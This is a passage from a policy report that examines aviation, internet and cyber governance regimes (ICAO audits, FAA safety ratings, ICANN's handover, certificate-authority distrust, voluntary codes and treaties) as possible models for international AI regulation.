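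### Which came first, the codes or the law?

The claim has some basis in the United States, where early pilots needed no licence. They could build an aircraft in the backyard and fly it without meeting any engineering standard, according to a history quoted in *Chaos in the Air*, an essay on the anti-government website The Voluntaryist.

Insurers tried to fill the gap. From July 1921, members of an association of aircraft underwriters agreed to insure an aircraft only after Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a private testing company, had registered it. That August, UL published *Rules of the Air*, a booklet containing the first American rules for civilian aircraft, according to UL (2019). The company also kept the first American registry of pilots and planes and ran an airworthiness certificate programme, according to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*.

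According to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, the Society of Automotive Engineers and the federal Bureau of Standards worked with the industry to prepare a longer text, the American Aeronautical Safety Code. It covered aircraft design, airfields, signals, traffic rules and the qualifications of airmen. Time magazine reported that the code took five years to prepare and filled 52 folio pages.

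Neither scheme could constrain a pilot who flew uninsured and ignored the engineers. FAA history, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, records that President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926 at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The Act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents, setting up airways and running navigation aids. Small airlines could hardly have afforded the navigation aids themselves, so regulation came with a large subsidy.

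The aviation industry was less united than Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, suggested when he called it "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Manufacturers distrusted each other and the lobby often failed to agree, according to the archivist Charles Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Several earlier bills had died in Congress. In Downs's account, the situation changed when a 1925 law paid private companies to carry airmail, which drew big investors into the business.

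By then much of Europe had been under international rules for several years. The Paris Convention of 1919 included annexes on airworthiness certificates, log books, crews and air traffic. The commission that maintained them held 29 sessions between 1922 and 1946, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The American codes may have given federal officials useful drafts, but they came after the first treaty and lasted only a few years before Congress acted.

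### How an aviation standard binds a state

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, replaced the Paris treaty and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal. Its main text is short on engineering. The detail is in annexes that ICAO writes and amends under a procedure unlike that of most treaties:

1. Under Article 37, states undertake to seek the highest practicable uniformity in their rules, and ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control.
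2. ICAO's Council adopts an annex by a two-thirds vote. On a Council of 36 governments, that takes 24.
3. The annex takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.
4. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or chooses a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. For an amendment it has 60 days. ICAO then tells every other state.

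A government that does nothing is therefore bound by a new ICAO standard, but it would have to act to join the Council of Europe's AI convention. ICAO has 193 members, so 97 would have to object to stop a standard that 24 governments had approved. An FAA page describes the standards as "presumptively binding".

Article 38 lets a state opt out of a standard by notifying ICAO, but under Article 33 other states must recognise its airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. This recognition lets a Kenyan pilot fly a Kenyan airliner to London without a British licence. If Kenya's medical test for pilots fell below those standards, Britain could stop accepting its licences. States cannot opt out over the high seas, where Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air binding.

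States can also refuse entry, because Article 6 bars scheduled international flights into a country without that country's permission. This power has mattered more than the convention's own penalties. The Council can rule on disputes, and states must keep out an airline that defies a final decision. But the Council did not decide a dispute between states on its merits until May 2025, when it found Russia responsible over the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner in 2014.

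### How Washington began to grade other regulators

For almost fifty years, nobody checked systematically whether governments applied the standards they had accepted. After an airliner flown by Colombia's Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island on 25 January 1990, killing 73 people, the FAA started to examine whether foreign aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, met ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the agency tested these assessments in 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States, then made the programme permanent in August 1992.

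FAA inspectors visit the authority with a checklist. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* explains that the checklist groups ICAO's standards into eight "critical elements". These include an aviation law, an organisation to apply it, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, continuing inspections and correction of the problems that inspectors find.

Two-thirds of the first authorities that the FAA assessed had deficiencies, according to a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). The FAA began publishing its ratings in September 1994 and has used only two ratings since 2000. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply to start flights to the United States, and American carriers may sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers (code-sharing). Airlines from a Category 2 country can generally keep their existing American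 routes but cannot add any.

While Mexico was in Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023, its airlines could not open new routes to the United States while US rivals could, and Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights. In April 2025, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

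The FAA tightened the system in 2022. Once it tells a country's aviation authority, even informally, of a safety concern that may lead to a reassessment, it now freezes the country's services at their current level instead of waiting for the result. It also stops accepting that authority's approvals under bilateral safety agreements. One reason the FAA gave for this in the Federal Register notice was "freedom from external pressures" to delay, which suggests that foreign governments had been lobbying.

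The FAA inspected other governments, judged whether they passed, and controlled access to the United States, but it used standards that those governments had helped to write and had accepted as members of ICAO. Without those standards, an American rating would have looked much more like a trade barrier.

### ICAO's audits become compulsory

In 1992, ICAO's Assembly noted that some states might be struggling to oversee their airlines. A voluntary assessment programme began in 1996, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Governments could request an assessment, and donations from other governments paid for it.

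ICAO carried out 67 of these assessments in two years. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* recounts that they confirmed weak oversight was a worldwide problem. The heads of national aviation authorities discussed the results in Montreal in November 1997 and made 38 recommendations, including mandatory audits. They argued that if ICAO audited every state and funded the audits from its regular budget, all states would be assessed by the same criteria and method. American ratings probably strengthened that argument, since governments that disliked their US rating had reason to want an international audit.

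The Assembly agreed to mandatory audits in 1998, and they began in January 1999. Every member had to sign the same agreement with ICAO, without changes. Graham Warwick wrote in Flight International that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers. That word is too strong, because ICAO can inspect a government but cannot ground an airline.

ICAO audits a state's ability to oversee aviation, using the same eight elements as the FAA. The first round covered crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO later added air traffic services, accident investigation and airports, and from 2005 its audits covered all the safety-related annexes. In 2013 it completed a move from fixed rounds to continuous monitoring, in which states update their information online and ICAO decides where to send auditors based on risk.

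Publication became stricter by stages.

| Period | Who could see the results |
|---|---|
| Voluntary assessments, from 1996 | Only the assessed state |
| Mandatory audits, from 1999 | The audited state, with a summary for all other members |
| Changes of 2004 to 2006 | All members in full, and the public in summary |
| After 2007 | All members immediately, for any unresolved "significant safety concern" |
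| After 2010 | The public too, for such concerns, once the Council had worked out how |

A significant safety concern means that a state is not overseeing its aviation industry well enough. It does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe, so publishing the concern can hurt a careful airline in a country with weak oversight. ICAO accepted this drawback because it had found that states fixed problems faster when others could see them.

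ICAO's findings also inform decisions that it has no power to make. The FAA includes them in the risk analysis it uses to choose which countries to reassess, and it can rely on outside information instead of visiting a country itself. An international body does the verification, and national governments impose the penalty of exclusion.

The voluntary stage lasted about three years and was useful mainly as a survey, which showed that the problem was common enough to justify auditing everyone. But when governments agreed to compulsory audits, the underlying standards had already bound them for decades, so only the audits changed from voluntary to compulsory.

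### Do the audits make flying safer?

The evidence that the audits work is weaker than their reputation suggests. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, compared with about a third of those the FAA first assessed. The FAA calls this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness", but both figures measure whether authorities met the standards, not how many accidents occurred.

The group of rated countries has also changed. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries that have no airline flying to the United States, no code-share with an American carrier and little contact with the agency. In 2022 it cut the waiting period before removal from four years to two. If 20 of 100 rated countries failed and ten of those were then removed, the pass rate would rise from 80% to 89% without any authority improving. The FAA also removes inactive countries that passed, so the true effect could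 be smaller or could lower the pass rate, but the removals make the two percentages hard to compare.

Accident rates are also hard to interpret. Flying became much safer both before and after 1992, thanks partly to better engines, radar, flight simulators and devices that warn pilots of high ground. States with strong regulators also tend to be richer and have newer aircraft. Audits plausibly helped, especially where an authority had no qualified inspectors, but the published ratings are not enough to determine by how much.

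Audits can also miss serious problems. In June 2020, a month after a crash in Karachi, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots might have cheated in their licensing exams. ICAO had audited Pakistan before, yet the allegation came from the government's own inquiry. The European Union and the United States barred Pakistan's national airline within weeks. The announcement was unreliable too, because many of the 262 pilots later turned out to have valid licences.

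Mutual recognition saves dozens of regulators from repeating the same tests, but it also spreads one regulator's mistakes to the others, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other authorities largely relied on the FAA. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA did.

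### An audit that airlines must pass to stay in the club

The airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), launched its own audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), in 2003. Auditors check an airline's management, flight operations, maintenance and other areas against several hundred standards, and the airline has to renew its registration about every two years. IATA later made registration a condition of membership, and by 2009 all its members were on the register.

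Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, was also a condition of membership, but for years it relied on self-assessment. IATA had outside auditors in place before it required its members to pass an audit. Airlines had a commercial reason to accept this, because each had been auditing its code-share partners separately and one shared audit was cheaper. The US government also requires American carriers to audit these partners, and it accepts IOSA for the purpose.

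IATA regularly reports fewer accidents per flight among registered airlines than among others. But well-run airlines are more likely to register, so the comparison is weak evidence that the audit itself reduces accidents.

### A voluntary scheme with its end date written in

ICAO's carbon scheme shows another way to move from voluntary to mandatory. The EU started to charge foreign airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe in 2012. China and the United States objected strongly, and the EU suspended the charge for long-haul flights to give ICAO time to find a global alternative. In October 2016 ICAO's Assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), with its timetable included:

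- From 2021 to 2026, only states that volunteer take part.
- From 2027 to 2035, all states with a significant share of international aviation are supposed to take part. The poorest countries, small islands and landlocked developing states are exempt unless they volunteer.

Airlines buy credits for their share of the sector's emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85% of the 2019 level. If the sector emits 20% more than the baseline, a sixth of its emissions are above it. An airline that emits 600,000 tonnes on covered routes must then buy credits for 100,000 tonnes. A route is covered only if the states at both ends take part, so airlines competing on it face the same rule.

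Participation grew from 88 states in 2021 to about 130 in 2026. The scheme's voluntary period ends in December 2026, and it has hardly been tested. Emissions stayed below the baseline during the pandemic, so airlines owed nothing for 2021 to 2023, and they have until 31 January 2028 to hand over credits for 2024 to 2026.

"Mandatory" may also overstate the obligation. The detailed rules are ICAO standards, so Article 38 lets a state notify ICAO that its own rules differ. China, India and Russia entered reservations to the Assembly's resolution in 2019, and the FAA set up a voluntary monitoring programme for American airlines that year. A state that ignores the 2027 date loses no landing rights under the scheme, and its absence also exempts competing airlines' flights on the same routes from the cost.

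Even so, the fixed date means that governments that want to stay out in 2027 have to go back on a timetable, whereas the signatories of the White House Accord said only that it may make sense to turn their steps into law "over time".

### Refusing entry to an aeroplane and to a model

Aviation's rules hold largely because aircraft have to land. An aircraft's owner needs a runway, fuel and permission from the state below, and officials can ground the aircraft. By contrast, people can use an AI model over a network from almost anywhere, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, although some AI services still need permission in practice.

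| AI service | Can a government refuse it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI built into cars, medical devices or aircraft | Yes, through product approval and customs | Software updates after approval |
| Models that banks, hospitals or ministries buy | Yes, through procurement and sector rules | Other users remain free to buy |
| Paid access for businesses through a cloud company | Mostly, if the seller has local staff, contracts or assets | Purchases through a foreign subsidiary |
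| Public chatbots and apps | Partly, through orders to developers, app stores and networks | Tools that disguise a user's location |
| Downloadable open-weight models | Hardly | Copies already in circulation |
| Models still under test at the developer | No, since no product has entered the country | The risk can still cross the border |

Italy has tried such a refusal. After its data protection authority issued an order in March 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, changed its privacy information and controls, and returned about four weeks later. The order worked because OpenAI wanted the Italian market and could identify most users there, but it would not have stopped anyone from running a model on their own computer.

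The summer 2026 incidents fall into the table's last row, so a ban on sales would not have stopped them. A foreign regulator could have helped only by requiring the developer's own government to supervise its tests, as ICAO's system requires an airline's home state to supervise the airline.

That similarity attracts people to the comparison. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries' AI regulation much as ICAO audits their aviation oversight. But ICAO's auditors had half a century of detailed annexes to check against, while an AI auditor would have a few general declarations and some new technical standards. ICAO also takes about two years to develop a typical standard, which would be slow for AI.

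The two industries also learn differently from accidents. Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, a state must hold an inquiry when a foreign aircraft crashes on its territory and someone dies or is seriously injured, and the aircraft's home state may send observers. A crash is harder to hide than an intrusion by an AI agent, and the developer usually holds most of the records of an AI incident.

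Countries that import AI would also have less leverage than the United States had in aviation. The United States could press other countries to improve because their airlines needed American airports, and it could do without most of their flights. Many of the leading AI developers are American, so other countries would have to threaten to shut out products that their own companies rely on. The EU or a large group of importing countries might be able to do this for cloud contracts and approved devices, where officials can identify the seller. A small country acting alone would probably lose more than the developer.

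## What does internet governance show?

Most of the rules that keep the internet working are voluntary, and few come from treaties. Engineers agree on technical standards, a private corporation in California coordinates domain names, and browser makers decide which companies may certify a website's identity. These rules became global because a network or company that ignored them would lose access to something it needed. Promises of good behaviour online have a much weaker record, since states and companies can break them and stay connected.

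### How engineers agree on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the main technical standards for moving data across the internet. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. A proposal usually goes through five steps:

1. An engineer posts a draft online.
2. A working group debates it on a public mailing list, and the group's chair judges whether there is rough consensus.
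3. Everyone at the IETF gets at least two weeks to comment.
4. A steering group of about 15 engineers reviews the text.
5. The IETF publishes it as a "proposed standard". It can become a full "internet standard" later, if at least two independent versions work together and engineers have used the design widely.

The IETF's motto comes from a 1992 speech by the computer scientist David Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group reaches rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accepted them all. Reasons count for more than numbers, so five people for a proposal and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if the hundred repeat an objection that the group has already answered. Chairs sometimes ask people in the room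 to hum for or against an idea, to gauge opinion without a count. "Running code" means that participants trust working software more than theory.

### Why networks follow standards that nobody enforces

The IETF cannot make anyone use its standards. But a company that invented its own email format could not exchange messages with anyone else, so it is better off using the common one. This is a coordination game, like the choice of a standard size for shipping containers.

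Governments still had some influence. The US Defense Department paid for the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, and required its own network, the ARPANET, to switch to them on 1 January 1983. To warn sites that had not converted, the network's managers briefly turned off the old protocol twice in 1982. Later in the decade, the American and several European governments favoured a rival set of protocols from the official international standards bodies. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to buy products that supported the rival set, but most of the world chose TCP/IP because it already worked and connected people to more computers. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

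Standards spread slowly when adopters gain little. The IETF published a new address system, IPv6, in 1995 because the old one would run out of addresses. A network that added IPv6 early still had to support the old system, and three decades later only about half of Google's users connected over IPv6.

Adoption is harder still when the benefit goes to someone else. Since 2000 the IETF has recommended that networks block outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood their targets. The filter takes some work to install and mostly protects other networks, and many networks still don't use it. So the same organisation, with the same open process, gets very different results depending on who benefits from a rule.

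### How an American contract became a global arrangement

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its central file, the root zone file, lists all the top-level domains, such as .com and .fr, and where to find them. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed much of the system under US government contracts until 1998. The Clinton administration wanted a private body to take over, and that September the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) began as a Californian non-profit. It signed an agreement with the US Commerce Department in November.

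ICANN makes rules through contracts. The companies that run top-level domains or sell names in them must accept its terms, and a company that refused could not sell .com names. They must also pass some of the terms on to customers. Since 1999, for example, anyone who registers a .com name has agreed to a procedure that lets a panel transfer the name to a trademark owner. The procedure works across borders without a treaty, although the losing side can still go to court.

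The US government kept a role in changing the root zone file. ICANN proposed each change, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) checked that ICANN had followed the procedure, and the company Verisign made the change. NTIA described its role as procedural. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, said that governments and others had argued for over a decade that no single state should hold this position, even if it interfered little. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made the arrangement harder to defend.

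On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role. Its paper *Promoting Internet Growth and Innovation Through Multistakeholder Internet Governance* (2014) presented this as the final phase of a privatisation that the government had outlined long before.

#### What made the handover acceptable

American politicians feared that another government, or the United Nations, would take over the role the United States was giving up. One reaction collected in ICANN (2014) was that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to "a government or government entity". NTIA had ruled this out from the start, with the condition that it would not accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution" (quoted in Weinstein, *NTIA Announces Intent to Transition Key Internet Domain Name Functions*). The head of the UN's telecommunications agency nevertheless welcomed the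 announcement (CircleID, 2014).

Others worried about ICANN itself. Milton Mueller, then a professor at Syracuse University, warned in CircleID's report that ICANN wanted autonomy like any organisation and that others would have to keep it in check. Businesses, engineers, civil society groups and governments spent two years working out how to do that. The final plan let the groups that ICANN serves reject its budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove its directors. It also made the decisions of an independent review panel binding. The IETF and the regional bodies that distribute internet addresses got service contracts, so they could in principle switch to another provider if ICANN served them badly.

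The change was also small in practice. The same staff kept processing the same requests, and ICANN stayed in California under American law. The US contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge in Texas refused a request from four states to stop the handover.

American authorities kept some influence. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN's board to reject a private equity firm's takeover of the .org registry, and the board rejected it two weeks later.

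ICANN is a good precedent for handing over a service that every country already uses and whose supervisor rarely intervenes. The United States gave up no commercial advantage when it ended its oversight of ICANN in 2016. The closest AI parallel might be a national testing institute whose results other countries had come to rely on. Asking the United States to give up control over how fast its companies develop AI would be a much larger request.

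### The treaty that divided governments in Dubai

In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai where states tried to revise the treaty on international telecommunications. The existing rules dated from 1988, when few people outside universities had used the internet. Delegates came from 151 states, and 89 had signed the revised treaty by the end, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Another 55 that could have signed did not.

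The treaty's supporters wanted rules that suited modern networks. ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)* (2012) lists the treaty's aims as interconnection, affordable and equitable access, and the free flow of information. The conference also passed resolutions to help landlocked countries and small islands. Many developing countries thought it unfair that governments had so little say over a network their economies depended on, while the US government still oversaw ICANN.

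Opponents thought the treaty would give governments a way to control the internet. They feared that new articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages could justify censorship. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) quotes the American delegation, which said the internet had brought huge benefits "all without UN regulation". Britain, Canada, Sweden and Kenya were among the countries that also said they could not sign.

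The conference's handling of its most disputed text made agreement harder. During a late session, the chairman tested support for a resolution on the ITU's role in internet policy and then declared it adopted. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* called this a last-minute vote, while the chairman said he had only wanted to gauge opinion. The next evening, delegates voted 77 to 33 to add a preamble line about states' right of access to telecommunication services.

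Governments had no reason to trust one another's later interpretations of the treaty, since some of its strongest supporters already censored their own networks. The opponents' fears look exaggerated only if one reads the text alone, which excludes the content of messages and comes with an internet resolution that is not binding. Not all of the 55 countries that did not sign in Dubai had rejected the treaty. ITU's *How many countries signed the treaty on the spot in Dubai?* explains that many delegations wanted to consult their capitals first.

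The new rules took effect on 1 January 2015 for the states that had accepted them, and the 1988 rules still applied to the rest. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* had warned of two parallel legal systems. The split caused little visible trouble because network companies exchange traffic under private contracts, so the opponents lost almost nothing by refusing the treaty. AI has no comparable private system that would keep limiting dangerous models if treaty talks failed.

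### Browser makers as enforcers

A browser shows that a connection is secure only if the website has a valid certificate, a digital file used to verify the site's identity. Dozens of companies and other organisations issue these certificates. Each browser or operating system relies on a list of issuers its maker trusts.

Issuers, also called certificate authorities (CAs), and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum in 2005 to agree on common rules. Its Baseline Requirements, in force since 2012, specify how an issuer must check that a customer controls a website and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate. A change needs the votes of two-thirds of the issuers voting and more than half of the browser makers. Outside auditors examine each issuer every year.

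The CA/Browser Forum cannot punish anyone, but browser makers can reject an issuer's certificates. In 2019 most issuers voted against shortening the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates with a longer life. Issuers complied because no website would buy a certificate that Safari rejected.

#### The removal of Entrust

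Entrust, an American company, was one of the oldest certificate issuers. In March 2024 it found that more than 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required piece of information. The error put no website in immediate danger, but the rules required Entrust to cancel the certificates within five days. It left many in use because cancelling them would disrupt its customers.

The delay was part of a longer pattern of problems, which *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces back to 2020. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected the incidents on a public page in May and asked Entrust for a plan. Entrust's response did not satisfy the browser makers, who had heard similar promises before.

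Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes Google's reasons, which were six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and no measurable progress. Google later moved the cut-off from around 1 November to 12 November to match a Chrome release. Certificates issued before the cut-off stayed valid until they expired, so websites had time to buy replacements from another issuer. Mozilla announced a similar measure at the end of July. In January 2025 Entrust sold this part of its business to a competitor, Sectigo.

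This worked for three reasons. Entrust could not sell certificates that major browsers rejected, while Google lost almost nothing by rejecting them. Customers could get an equivalent product within hours. Anyone could also examine the evidence, because issuers must report their mistakes publicly and Chrome requires every new certificate to appear in a public log. Larger issuers are harder to remove. Google and Mozilla decided in 2017 to stop trusting Symantec, which had a big share of the market, and the process took more than a year.

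The enforcers are hard to hold to account. A few American companies decide which issuers the world's browsers trust, and Google also issues certificates, so it can remove its own competitors. Issuers have no independent body to appeal to. The EU responded with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from government-supervised issuers. Hundreds of security researchers objected to earlier drafts, fearing that browser makers could no longer act quickly against a bad issuer.

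### Promises of good conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for what states do online. Among other things, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams. It should also help another state whose infrastructure is under attack, if asked.

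The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's military intelligence service over the attack. Russia's representative had helped to write the norm against such attacks, so agreement on the wording did not guarantee restraint.

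The norms have had more influence on diplomacy. Every UN member endorsed them again in 2021. When the EU blamed Russia in May 2022 for disabling satellite internet modems at the start of its invasion of Ukraine, it noted that Russia had accepted the expectations it was breaking. Citing a state's own commitment makes an accusation easier to justify and may help allies agree on sanctions. Nobody knows how many attacks the norms have prevented, because states hide both their operations and their decisions not to carry them out.

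President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018, and more than 50 states and well over 100 companies endorsed its nine principles at the start. Supporters promise, for example, to protect elections from foreign interference and to stop companies from hacking back at their attackers. About 80 states and several hundred companies have now joined, including the United States in 2021, but Russia and China have not.

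The 2018 Paris Call set up no reporting system, so there is little evidence of what its supporters changed. It kept governments and companies talking. Working groups published proposals in 2021, and in 2024 France and Britain started separate talks on commercial hacking tools, a subject close to one of the Call's nine principles. The results are modest for one of the widest declarations of its kind. Its 2026 namesake on AI at least promises a public repository of evaluations, which outsiders could check.

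### The EU's disinformation codes

EU lawmakers have attached a voluntary code to a law. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed in 2018 to the code, which targets disinformation, meaning false content spread deliberately to deceive. After criticism from the European Commission, 34 signatories presented a stronger version in June 2022 with 44 commitments and 128 measures. The Commission notes that signatories decide for themselves which commitments to accept.

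Nine academics examined the first reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted under the new code. They found that 55% of the required written answers were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023.

By then the EU had adopted the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including to elections. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2025 it accepted the code as a benchmark for this duty. The code remains voluntary, but the Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) explains that full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. Since 1 July 2025, independent auditors have had to check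 every year whether the large platforms keep their commitments under the code.

The platforms reduced their promises just before this happened. The figures come from Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025).

| Subject | Commitments in 2022 | Commitments in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
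| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| All subjects | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Google's search engine, its advertising service, YouTube, and Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn all withdrew from every commitment on fact-checking. Some cuts had causes other than the audits. Google needed fewer commitments on political advertising because it had already announced that it would stop carrying it in the EU, in response to a separate law. Still, the timing suggests that companies took their promises more seriously once someone could hold them to account, and that some then preferred to promise less.

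It is less clear that the legal link has improved what platforms do. *Accountability in name only*, a study based on platform reports and a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers still have a marginal role and see little of how platforms use their work. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) reported that Meta removed 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, about 1.2% of which broke its rules on misinformation or fake accounts and similar behaviour. The article notes that such totals do not show how much harmful material the company missed.

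The law still applies to companies that leave the code or refuse to sign it. The Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaking the Act's transparency rules, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to correct some of the problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The EU's AI code has a similar design, so its signatories may also drop some commitments when the terms are next revised.

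### A cybercrime treaty that states negotiated

States still negotiate treaties for the internet. The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, after a process that Russia began. It requires parties to criminalise acts such as breaking into computers and online fraud, and to share electronic evidence. The convention did not grow out of a company pledge, and major technology companies and civil society groups criticised it throughout the talks, partly because governments could use it to obtain data about critics abroad.

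By 4 December 2026, the UN Convention against Cybercrime had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it, all with reservations (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed, but it belongs to the Council of Europe's older Convention on Cybercrime, which had 82 parties in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*).

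Governments are already discussing additions, some of them about AI. A UN meeting in January 2027 is to consider whether to negotiate a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and that Russia wants to cover the criminal use of AI. The EU wants evidence of a gap first, and Britain has asked whether existing treaties already cover the conduct. These proposals concern people who misuse AI and would do little to regulate how a developer tests or releases a model.

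### Which AI rules resemble internet standards?

Protocols that connect AI systems spread much as the IETF's standards do. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year without any government telling them to. Every company that supports the protocol makes it more useful to the others. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes it as an open standard that lets AI tools connect to outside data. Their publication used it to let AI assistants search a library of platforms' audit reports.

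Companies adopted the protocol because it was useful, but that does not mean it was safe. The first version had no standard way to check whether a user had permission to connect, and its developers added one in March 2025. Safety features can spread with a protocol if they are in it from the start, because a product that left them out would be incompatible.

| AI rule | Closest internet case | What happens to a company that ignores it |
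|---|---|---|
| Protocol for connecting models to tools | IETF standards | Its products connect to fewer others |
| Request not to train on a website's content | The robots.txt file | Little, unless a court or a website can stop it |
| Independent tests before release | Forged-address filters, certificate audits | Little, unless a buyer or authority demands the tests |
| Delay or shutdown of a dangerous model | UN norms of 2015 | It may gain ground on competitors |

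Robots.txt shows the limits of a technical standard without enforcement. Since 1994 website owners have used this small file to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages, but programs can ignore the request. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in 2022. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its software to get around such requests, which Perplexity disputed. Since 2025 an IETF group has been working on a standard way for website owners to state whether developers may use their content for AI, which would make the requests more precise but would not oblige anyone to obey them.

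Promises to test, delay or shut down a model have the same weakness, because a developer that skips a test can still sell its model to every customer and run it on every network. The IETF could help write a common format for test results, but that would not give a developer a reason to run a test that might delay its next release.

The certificate system suggests a possible remedy, in which a few gatekeepers refuse products that fail an agreed check. For AI, the gatekeepers might be cloud companies or app stores. Browser makers could drop Entrust with little disruption because websites could buy certificates from other companies, but a cloud company that dropped a leading AI model would lose customers who wanted it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would also be judging their own models, or those of companies they have invested in. The gatekeepers would also need better evidence, because any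 engineer can look up a faulty certificate in a public log, while AI developers usually keep safety test results private until they decide to publish them.

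## Would the United States, China and other governments sign?

The United States and China have both endorsed loose declarations on AI, but by early December 2026 neither had accepted an international text that would let outsiders check its companies' most advanced models. Many smaller countries want such checks, but few of them host a leading developer.

### What the United States rejects and what it accepts

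*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech given in New Delhi in February 2026, is the plainest official statement of the American position. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local, that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors, and that centralised control in the name of safety could become tyrannical. He advised other governments against joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

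He offered them American technology, with new financing to help developing countries buy it. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents. The administration therefore seems willing to see common technical rules spread abroad, as long as companies write them and no international body imposes them.

At the same summit, the United States, China and more than 80 other governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration is voluntary, deals mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and sets no limits on frontier models.

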